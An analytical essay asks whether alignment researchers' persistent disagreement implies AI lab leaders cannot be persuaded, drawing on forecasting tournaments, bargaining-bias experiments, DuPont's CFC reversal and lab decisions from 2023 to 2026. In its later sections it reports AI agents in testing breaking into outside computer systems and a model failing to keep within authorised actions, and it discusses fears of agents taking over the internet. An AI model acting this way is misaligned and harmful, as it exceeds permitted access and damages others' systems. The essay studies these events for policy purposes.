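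Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both groups expected green technology to develop faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both hydrogen and these AI benchmarks, which made them more accurate on the benchmarks but less accurate on hydrogen. A general enthusiasm for technology, rather than special insight into AI, could explain both results.

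The researchers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. They couldn't, because participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. Individual forecasters also did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. These results weaken the reader's argument from the superforecasters' record, especially on AI, but they don't show that the most worried participants have better judgement.

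The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a newer project that repeatedly surveys a panel of experts about AI, which could eventually show whether their views are converging. On average, the experts expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI had developed along the lines of a "rapid" scenario. That is a forecast of other people's opinions, and the organisers corrected their report after critics objected that it presented the number as an ordinary probability. The 23% figure doesn't show whether experts disagree any less than they did in 2022.

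### How far this applies to the alignment debate

With only 11 people in each group, one or two participants could change a median noticeably. Some of the answers appear to have been unstable. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if repeated AI disasters happened was 37% in the ten-minute version of the question and 17% in the longer version.

Very small probabilities are also hard to state reliably. The sceptics' initial estimates ranged from one in a billion to 3%. In log-odds, that range is about three times the gap between the two groups' medians. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. An institute staff member thought the format would affect the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested it on them.

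The choice of participants may matter more. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 study, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants and some of the material the sceptics read. The organisers also looked for collaborative people, who may have been easier to talk to than typical members of either camp. In the tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long funded and promoted work on AI risk. The experts therefore weren't a representative sample of people who know about AI.

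Few of the participants resembled the MIRI debaters. Most of the concerned group's estimates were closer to Christiano's than to Yudkowsky's, and none was above 65%. Most of the sceptics had come to the subject as generalists, while Christiano and Shah had worked on alignment for years. Christiano put the probability of AI takeover at 22%. With an illustrative 95% for Yudkowsky, the two men were 73 percentage points apart, about three times the gap between the two groups' medians in the 2023 study. In log-odds, the men were closer together than the groups, with a gap of 4.2 compared with 5.8.

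The sceptics and the concerned group may also have disagreed less about what to do than about how large the risk was. Several sceptics thought even their own low estimates were worryingly high. One said that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both were far too high.

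## The inference from alignment researchers to lab leaders

The people who run AI companies decide how fast to build more capable systems and which precautions to take, so it matters a great deal whether anyone can persuade them. The researchers' failure to agree looks like a bad sign, and the argument for thinking so has five steps:

1. Alignment researchers had time, knowledge and goodwill when they argued about AI risk.
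2. They still did not converge.
3. Lab leaders, meaning chief executives and other senior decision-makers at companies that build frontier AI, have less time for the question and more to lose by accepting that AI is very dangerous.
4. Having more to lose makes people harder to persuade.
5. So talking to lab leaders will not bring them round.

Soares takes the first two steps of this inference. He also thought an extra hour with another leader of his field would achieve little, but he seems to have meant people who lead research or make grants. He didn't mention their financial interests.

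The fourth step came up in a Twitter discussion in 2022. Kerry Vaughan had accused groups trying to build AGI of recklessly endangering the world despite knowing the risks. Michael Page answered that they didn't really know the risks, because nobody had set out the case clearly enough. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that better arguments alone would be enough, because he thought it was really hard to convince people that their job does more harm than good. A reader of Soares's 2023 essay similarly said that researchers who make AI more capable have vast incentives to believe it poses no existential risk.

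Another reader of that essay came closest to the whole inference, though nobody in these discussions put all five steps together. This reader thought people in a debate almost never change each other's minds, blamed a flaw in human psychology, and predicted that researchers who make AI more capable would "forever disagree" with alignment researchers for the same reason. But the prediction wasn't about chief executives, and it didn't depend on what anyone had to lose.

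The inference would be fairly safe if lab leaders faced a larger version of the researchers' obstacle. But Soares and Christiano had already heard most of each other's arguments, and the remaining questions were hard to test. A chief executive who has never worked through the arguments may not be stuck in that way. Having less time for the question could make a leader easier to persuade, as it may have done for some of the researchers Gates interviewed. The main reason to expect leaders to be harder to persuade is what they have to lose.

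### How taking a side affects judgement

Some of the best evidence on this comes from experiments with legal disputes. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff had 98 business students negotiate in pairs over a road accident. One student played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver of the car. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence, knew that the other had read them, and guessed how much a real judge had awarded. They earned a reward for a close guess.

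Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and each student lost $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they never settled, the motorcyclist got the judge's award of $30,560. The outcome counted towards the students' course grades.

In earlier experiments with this kind of dispute, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as the defendants'. In the 1997 experiment, half the pairs negotiated in the usual way, and their guesses were $21,783 apart on average. The other students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

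| | Usual procedure (26 pairs) | Listed their own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average number of five-minute periods used | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Nine pairs failed to settle under the usual procedure, compared with one among those who had listed their weaknesses. The researchers had earlier tried telling people about the bias, which had no effect. People expected their opponent to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

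A gap in guesses doesn't prove that taking a side caused the failure to settle, since stubborn people might both guess in their own favour and refuse to compromise. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Colin Camerer addressed this problem in an experiment published in 1995. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, explains that some participants learned their role before reading the file, while others learned it only after reading the file and making their guesses. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. The suggested reason is that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate already made.

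The size of this effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment and again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles first, but the effect was much smaller. Their Bayesian analysis gave most of the credibility to there being no effect. They still considered the replication a success, and they found that the effect was entirely due to how people weighed the legal arguments. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also blame selective evaluation of evidence, and they report the same bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

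People can become biased even when they have almost nothing to lose. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports on 391 law students who acted out a Supreme Court case in class, each randomly assigned to argue for the government, argue for the defendant, or act as a judge. Within 40 minutes, over half of those arguing for the government predicted that it would win, compared with under a fifth of those arguing against it. The student judges were in between. Reminding students to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference.

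In one semester, students held their roles for five days instead of half an hour, and the gap between the two sides was smaller. Spamann also cites research in which people stayed biased after giving up their role, when they no longer had a motive to favour their former side. He therefore avoids calling the bias "self-serving".

If students can become biased within 40 minutes of being given a side, then alignment researchers who have argued publicly about AI for years are probably biased too, which makes the contrast between them and lab leaders less sharp. The researchers' failure to converge may already reflect much of the bias that is supposed to make lab leaders harder to persuade.

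Larger stakes may still make the bias harder to remove. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) gave 468 law students a similar injury case. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in the students' predictions of the court's decision, but not in their views about what settlement would be fair. The method didn't work when other researchers tried it with practising lawyers in real cases. Those researchers suggested that the lawyers might have been too invested in the outcome. Stark and Milyavsky also describe a study of 2,000 civil trials in California, in which litigants and their lawyers commonly rejected offers better than what they got at trial. The lawyers' experience made no difference to how often they did this.

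Real cases differ from classroom ones in many ways besides the stakes, so this comparison is only suggestive. None of these experiments gave some people a small stake and others a very large one. Bias also varies between people. Stark and Milyavsky found that it was stronger in students who were uncomfortable with ambiguity and wanted a definite answer. There are only a handful of leading AI companies, so one chief executive's character could matter more than how chief executives behave on average.

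There is also some evidence that talking helps even when both sides have something to lose. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, had people negotiate under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money. The more biased the two sides were about what was fair, the longer the strikes lasted. But they were less biased after negotiating than before. These negotiators had to reach a deal or lose money to the delay, whereas a lab leader can usually end a conversation about AI risk without penalty.

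### DuPont's reversal on CFCs

The chemical company DuPont had far more at stake than these students. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, spent years arguing that the evidence was too weak to justify strict controls. But in 1975 it publicly promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health.

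DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs in 1986, and the following year governments agreed in Montreal to roughly halve production by the end of the century. Three US senators then asked the company to keep its promise and stop production altogether. On 4 March 1988, its chief executive, Richard Heckert, replied that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March, a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over heavily populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

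So a company with a lot of money at stake resisted an argument for 14 years, then changed its policy very quickly after a new measurement. The old promise probably helped, because DuPont had already said what kind of evidence it would accept. Heckert could agree that the evidence was now good enough without agreeing that the company's critics had been right since 1974.

DuPont also had advantages that an AI company lacks. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could hope to sell the chemicals that replaced them. The Montreal Protocol would also restrict its competitors. A company that makes only AI would risk its whole business by making a similar decision, and its rivals might carry on. The ozone layer was also thinning slowly enough for scientists to measure the damage in time. Yudkowsky expects no such warning from AI, or none that leaves enough time to act.

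### Obstacles to having the conversation

The inference assumes that lab leaders will hear the arguments and reject them. But they may not hear the arguments in much detail, partly because their own staff are reluctant to discuss them in public.

At the end of 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture tried to hold a new series of discussions modelled on the MIRI dialogues. It invited some independent researchers and people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Open Philanthropy, ARC, MIRI and the grant-maker FTX Future Fund, giving priority to those at the AI companies. Each pair would type to each other in a private channel for about two hours, usually about how hard alignment is. If a moderator was available, they would help the pair look for cruxes. Participants could edit the transcript afterwards or block its publication.

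Most of the people Conjecture contacted were very interested, but it reported that many later said their organisations would not let them share their views publicly. Four people agreed to take part, one each from ARC, DeepMind and OpenAI, and one independent researcher. OpenAI then strongly recommended that its employee not publish, and the employee's discussion stayed private as a result. When Conjecture paused the project, it had only two discussions ready to publish, one with Christiano and one with Wentworth.

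The DeepMind participant objected that readers might get the wrong idea about his company. The transcript was late because Conjecture still had to tidy it up, and nobody had yet asked DeepMind to approve it. He didn't expect heavy scrutiny, and said the idea that DeepMind had discouraged him from talking about AI risk was mostly inaccurate.

Another commenter asked whether Open Philanthropy and MIRI had silenced their staff. Conjecture replied that it had over-generalised. It said that people at Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and MIRI just hadn't been interested at the time, while people at Anthropic had stayed out because the company was very strict about public communications and worried about bad publicity.

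The only clear cases of employers hindering debate are therefore at OpenAI and Anthropic. That is still a serious problem for public debate, because these are two of the companies whose decisions matter most. But it doesn't show that their leaders were hard to persuade, since a company can stop its staff from publishing a debate and still let them argue with the chief executive in private.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought silence was a much bigger obstacle than self-interest. In a 2022 reply to Habryka, he said fear for one's salary was only a small part of the explanation. He argued that machine learning researchers could talk far more about AGI without coming close to having to resign, and that many of them could easily find other good jobs. He thought many people had never heard the argument for AI risk in any detail, despite the huge number of introductions to it.

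He blamed this on how slowly the subject spread within machine learning. Researchers who became worried usually didn't tell their colleagues, because AGI sounded like science fiction and they didn't want to seem strange. Colleagues might also see the worry as an attack on their field. And scientists rarely see it as their job to forecast a technology decades ahead, or to avoid research because of where it might lead.

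Bensinger proposed that people say very bluntly what they thought about AGI, so that the subject would stop seeming disreputable. He quoted an example of Yudkowsky's from 2014, in which a careful essay by Stephen Hawking failed to break the public silence about AGI, but Elon Musk broke it by tweeting about Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and then comparing AI to "summoning the demon".

A commenter who had worked in a large technology company's AI laboratory said that colleagues found AGI safety a distracting topic, even over lunch, and a rude one because it implied that their work was harmful. Bringing it up also made the speaker look like a member of an unpopular group. The commenter concluded that most people in the field decide which moral problems are theirs by watching what their peers reward and punish, so good arguments don't achieve much. If so, talking to researchers one at a time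 is slow, but many of them might change together once the subject becomes respectable.

Another commenter gave the simpler explanation that the arguments aren't very strong, and that they seem widely accepted because the people they convince are the ones who keep discussing them. Gates's interviews suggest that both explanations are partly right. Most of the researchers interviewed knew little about alignment, as Bensinger would expect, but only about half found each argument valid once they had heard it.

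Bensinger was describing 2022, and his account probably fits the present less well. Hinton and Bengio began warning about AI in 2023, which made it harder to dismiss the worry as one only outsiders held.

### Differences between a debate and a decision

Even if lab leaders hear the arguments and have a lot to lose, the researchers' failure to agree may be a poor guide to what leaders will do. The researchers had a stake in the debate too. Yudkowsky had been warning about AI for many years, and MIRI existed largely because of those warnings. Christiano and Shah had built research programmes on the assumption that people can learn to align AI step by step. To change their minds, any of them would have had to admit in public that much of their work had been misdirected. A chief executive who decides to delay a product can call it good engineering, without telling anyone that an opponent was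 right.

MIRI had also deliberately invited people who disagreed with its staff, and two people whose views start closer together have less disagreement to resolve. The inference doesn't account for lab leaders' initial views, and some of them started close to the people who worry about AI risk. As a commenter on Bensinger's post pointed out, the founders or leaders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic included some of the earliest people to take that risk seriously.

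This last point is a problem for both sides. People who run AI companies can believe in the danger, so their position doesn't make the belief too hard for all of them to hold. But they built the technology anyway. According to Bensinger, one of the main reasons for founding OpenAI was Musk's fear of what Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might do with AGI. For Musk, worrying about AGI was a reason to help build it before somebody else did.

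Persuading a leader that AI is dangerous is therefore different from persuading them to take a particular precaution. The second task can be easier, because a precaution may be worthwhile at many different levels of risk. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is p, a catastrophe would cost L, and a precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk. The precaution is worth taking if

p × r × L > C, or p > C / (r × L).

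The table uses invented numbers, with the cost of a catastrophe set at 1,000.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worth taking if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tests before each release | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| A long delay for safety research | 20 | 20% | 10% |
| Stopping, if rivals stop too | 300 | 50% | 60% |
| Stopping alone while rivals continue | 300 | 5% | never |

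Christiano, who puts the chance of takeover at 22%, would support the tests and the delay. Yudkowsky, assigned 95% here for illustration, would also support stopping if rivals stopped too. They would agree on the tests and the delay without having resolved any of their disagreement about AI. Someone who puts the risk at 2%, roughly the median superforecaster's estimate in the 2022 tournament, would support the tests.

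The last row is the hardest case for anyone trying to persuade a single leader. If rivals carry on, stopping removes too little of the risk to justify what the company would give up, even when catastrophe is certain. A leader could therefore accept everything Yudkowsky says about the danger and still refuse to stop alone. Further argument about the probability would not help, because the leader would need some assurance about what the other companies will do.

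The precautions people agree on also tend to be the ones that require little sacrifice. If Yudkowsky is right, extra tests won't save anyone, and a leader who agrees to them may feel that the problem is under control. Yudkowsky would then have good reason to think that persuading leaders to take small steps had achieved very little. Christiano would reply that small steps gain time and help researchers learn things they need to know. So we can't say how useful these partial agreements are without returning to the dispute about AI.

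Money can also affect a leader's decision without affecting their beliefs. A leader who counts only the company's losses from a catastrophe, and not everyone else's, uses a much smaller L, which raises every threshold in the table. This leader needs different incentives, such as legal liability, more than better arguments.

These points weaken the inference. The dialogues are decent evidence that a lab leader who has already thought hard about AI and disagrees with Yudkowsky won't come to share his near-certainty through conversation. They are much weaker evidence that the same leader would refuse a specific precaution.

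### How divided experts can help a reluctant leader

Disagreement between researchers could also influence lab leaders by letting them choose the expert whose advice is most convenient, which doesn't depend on how stubborn anyone is.

Suppose a leader hears from three respected researchers who put the risk of catastrophe at 5%, 20% and 90%. A leader who averages them gets about 38%, but one who listens only to the most optimistic gets 5%. With the numbers in the table above, the second leader would run extra tests but wouldn't delay, and could still truthfully say that they had taken expert advice.

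Something similar happened in the bargaining experiments, where the case file contained evidence for both sides, so each student could find reasons to favour their own. Thompson and Loewenstein found that people's views of fairness became more biased when they had background information about the dispute, or when a strike would cost one side more than the other. A divided field makes the question less clear, which leaves more room for a convenient answer.

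Leaders can also choose their experts through hiring, before hearing any advice. Researchers who think a company's work is likely to kill everyone mostly won't want to work there, and the company may not want them. Its leaders will then hear mainly from people who think the work can go well. Even leaders who are completely open to argument could end up with a one-sided picture this way.

Even a leader who picks Christiano over Yudkowsky has an adviser whose estimate would be alarming in most industries. To get a reassuring one, the leader has to go outside alignment research, for example to LeCun or the sceptical superforecasters, and could do so even if alignment researchers agreed completely. Most of the sceptics in the 2023 study said alignment researchers' opinions wouldn't change their forecasts, and a leader could take the same attitude.

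Researchers could reduce this problem without agreeing on a probability. Christiano and Yudkowsky already agree that AI systems have a good chance of disempowering humanity, so a lab leader can't avoid that claim by siding with one of them. A short list of precautions that both would support could be more useful to the leader than another long account of where they differ.

### Dividing effort between talk, research and evidence

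Someone who accepts the whole inference should spend little time trying to persuade lab leaders. Technical research then looks like a better use of time, and it can influence what leaders do even if they never change their minds. In the formula above, cutting a precaution's cost to a tenth has the same effect as making the leader think catastrophe is ten times as likely. If researchers shorten a safety test from ten days to one, a company may adopt it even if its chief executive still thinks the risk is small. This works less well for getting a company to stop development, because no technical advance makes it cheap to give up the product.

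If the main obstacle is that the arguments can't be tested, more of the effort should go into evidence. The DuPont case suggests asking lab leaders, while they still don't expect a sufficient warning, to state what they would treat as one. That would make the evidence harder for them to explain away when it came. They might also agree to write down the main weaknesses in their own safety plans. This takes very little time, but it failed with practising lawyers, so it may not achieve much.

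Bensinger's explanation implies that more discussion is needed, especially with people who have never heard the case in detail. This includes employees as well as chief executives, because leaders depend on their staff and hear from them every day. A company that forbids public debate makes this discussion harder, so persuading it to relax those rules could help more than winning any one argument with its leaders.

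If leaders already accept the danger but fear that their rivals will carry on, they need to talk to one another and to governments about what each would do if the others agreed. Alignment researchers can help by working out which of its rivals' commitments a company could verify. That work depends much less on whether Yudkowsky or Christiano is right about the odds.

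## What preceded changes in lab leaders' decisions, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies have made several public decisions about how fast to build more powerful systems. If leaders with a lot to lose are nearly impossible to persuade, argument should have had little influence on any of these decisions. Looking at what happened just before each one gives a rough test of that claim. However, most of the decisions come from two companies, and much of the evidence about the leaders' reasons comes from the leaders themselves.

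### The statement on extinction

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the statement.

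The leaders of all three companies had publicly accepted that AI might cause extinction, but this did not slow the companies' work on more powerful models. Signing also committed them to very little, because the sentence specifies no probability, precaution or date. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it as easily as someone who puts it at 95%.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei explained that a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so he thought studying them to make later models safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote this three years later, when he had a change of position to explain. But the view is coherent, since a person can believe in a danger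 and still think a delay would not reduce it.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic made a more specific promise in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes slightly softer wording, in which the system "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training.

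Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a 38-page essay from January 2026 in which Amodei was still warning of civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and wisely. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought the essay nonetheless affirmed Amodei's commitment to racing. He read Amodei as saying that others would go ahead regardless.

On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) published a third version of the policy, without the promise to pause. Firstpost reports that the company told reporters competition had increased and governments had not regulated AI effectively. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, gives two more of the company's reasons: the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for, and if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections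 would set the pace, which could make the world less safe.

Anthropic's argument was about stopping alone, which a leader can accept at any estimate of the risk. It did not claim that AI had turned out to be less dangerous. The remark about consensus also shows that expert disagreement can affect lab leaders in another way, without anyone at Anthropic being stubborn. The company had hoped others would copy its promise, and the promise looked much less useful when they did not share its view of the danger.

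Semafor quotes a board member who preferred responding flexibly over tying the company to the mast, as Ulysses had his crew do to him because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. A promise to pause serves the same purpose, since a company needs it most when competition makes pausing difficult. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now gave no weight to any AI company's safety promises.

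Anthropic still objected to pausing alone that summer. It had offered to slow down only if all its rivals did too, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company as saying that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not produce the wider public discussion that was missing.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training and shifted resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August. The pause was short. In "Path to Astra", published in September, OpenAI said it had restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. Within a week of the restart, it began releasing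 a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that Altman had raised the possibility of a joint voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting. Former researchers had been issuing widely shared warnings, and employees had resigned. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A company with such a shortage gives up less than usual by training fewer models.

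Later in September, after further breaches, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. At the end of the month, Reuters reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

All these decisions followed failures in OpenAI's own systems, so justifying them didn't require winning a theoretical argument about future AI. An ordinary engineering company might also stop work on a product that kept breaking into other people's computers.

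### What Amodei says changed his mind

On 12 September, Amodei called on the whole industry to improve AI's capabilities more slowly, though not to stop training models. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outside evaluators confirm that they had done so.

Amodei said two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the July attack. He acknowledged that it had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but thought that a more capable group of agents with equally bad aims could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet. Anthropic had had similar but less serious incidents, and he thought every company should act as though the July attack had happened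 to it.

He also had an answer to his old question about what to do with the extra time. He now thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong in AI and how to prevent it, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His view is much closer to Christiano's and Shah's than to that of Yudkowsky, who doubts that lessons from weaker systems will be enough. Events led Amodei to support a slower pace, but he did not come to believe that disaster is nearly certain.

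Several other events preceded Amodei's essay, though he did not list them as reasons. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei used the same phrase for his plan and linked it to a website of that name. Days before his essay, researchers at Anthropic had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that one of them, Jacob Coxon, brought these concerns into the mainstream when he resigned. A chief executive has good reason to credit evidence rather than his staff for changing his mind, so the two reasons Amodei listed do not rule out his staff's influence.

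Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all supported the proposal. Amodei had committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. ETV Bharat reported at the time that on 15 September he implied the industry did not need to slow down and pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump also opposed a slowdown, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

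### What became of the pledges

Anthropic began to carry out its promise about evaluators within five weeks, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees got company computers, office space and access to internal tools, and they could publish their findings without prior approval, although Anthropic could remove certain kinds of confidential information. OpenAI had promised a matching step but had not yet taken it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

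In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz later judged that both companies were doing good things by letting evaluators in, but that neither gave them all the access that "employee-like" implies. He attributed this to the expense and inconvenience of protecting trade secrets from the evaluators.

Trade secrets limited what METR could publish in a separate study, which had begun before Amodei made his pledge. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder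 to check. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details could help other developers go faster.

The doubling shows how much Amodei would have to slow down just to return to the old pace. Nearly all of the year that METR measured came before his September essay, so the doubling is not evidence that he broke his word.

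His first measures were small by comparison. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by then. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Even if all progress had stopped for those six weeks, Anthropic's pace over a full year would have fallen only from 1.9 times the old rate to about 1.7 times (1.9 × 46/52).

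Amodei also said Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research to make future models more capable. He thought a law should require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026) called the 14 days inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h instead of stopping, and he now thought 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50.

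Häggström assumed, for the sake of argument, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to become extremely capable. The table shows the most time each waiting period could add under that assumption.

| Waiting period for each generation | Added over six generations |
|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic adopted | 84 days |
| 60 days, the low end of Amodei's proposed law | 360 days |
| 90 days, the high end | 540 days |

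Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these assumptions, his proposed law would gain about a year or a year and a half, while his company's rule would gain less than three months. He was willing to take the less demanding precaution alone but wanted everyone to take the more demanding one together. Given the argument about stopping alone, this is roughly what one would expect from a leader who believes in the danger.

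OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued for limits on how far AI should surpass people, and said these limits could rise as safeguards improved. They also wanted developers to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the September pause as evidence that the company was serious. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* points out that it was still unclear whether the pause had ended, and that Altman and Brockman had not suggested a way to enforce their limits.

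### Whether events or arguments did the work

OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence that events changed leaders' decisions, because each came soon after something went wrong. Amodei's history also supports this reading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, when he was the lead author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", with Christiano among his co-authors. He took the arguments seriously for ten years before calling for slower progress, and he attributes that call to a few months of faster progress and one attack.

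But Amodei needed the arguments to interpret what had happened. The July attack did little damage, and someone who had never thought about alignment might have fixed the security hole and moved on. Amodei considered the agents' aims and abilities separately, then asked what would happen if the abilities grew while the aims stayed the same. Soares and Yudkowsky made a version of this argument to Ngo and Shah in 2021. Amodei also worried about AI that speeds up its own development, which was central to Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson in 2008.

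Comparing the leaders also suggests that the arguments mattered. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had endorsed the 2023 warning about extinction, while Zuckerberg and Huang had not.

| | Before summer 2026 | After the July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the 2023 statement (Altman, Amodei, Hassabis) | Did not call for a general slowdown | Supported one |
| Did not sign (Zuckerberg, Huang) | Did not call for a general slowdown | Opposed one |

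The pattern fits the idea that leaders needed both arguments and events to change their decisions. The second group did not change course despite the events, and the first group had not done so before the summer, when it had only the arguments. Similarly, Hinton and Bengio had known the arguments for years before ChatGPT made them seem urgent.

Five people are far too few to establish this, and their interests could explain the same pattern. A slowdown would reduce the need for the chips Nvidia sells. Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead, so they might have liked a general slowdown. But a slowdown among the leaders would also have given Meta time to catch up, so if Zuckerberg had supported one, self-interest could have explained that too. The self-interest explanation is hard to test because it would fit either answer.

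Zuckerberg also showed some concern for safety. He had delayed a model, and that September Meta joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI in signing a White House agreement on independent evaluation, even though the companies' leaders disagreed about slowing down.

Amodei was probably still responding to the July attack when Anthropic delayed in November. He said no incident was behind the delay, but he had told companies to act as though the attack had happened to them. OpenAI's proposal that month is a slightly better example of argument alone producing a decision. It built on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) notes. Pachocki's argument therefore came shortly before his chief executive's change of position, though both men had also lived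 through that summer's events.

Arguments may have had more effect on employees than on chief executives. If an employee resigns because the arguments about AI risk persuaded them, and the chief executive slows down to avoid losing more people, argument has changed the company's decision indirectly, through pressure on the chief executive. Amodei describes something similar in recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that some candidates mention a safety practice mainly to show Anthropic that they would fit in.

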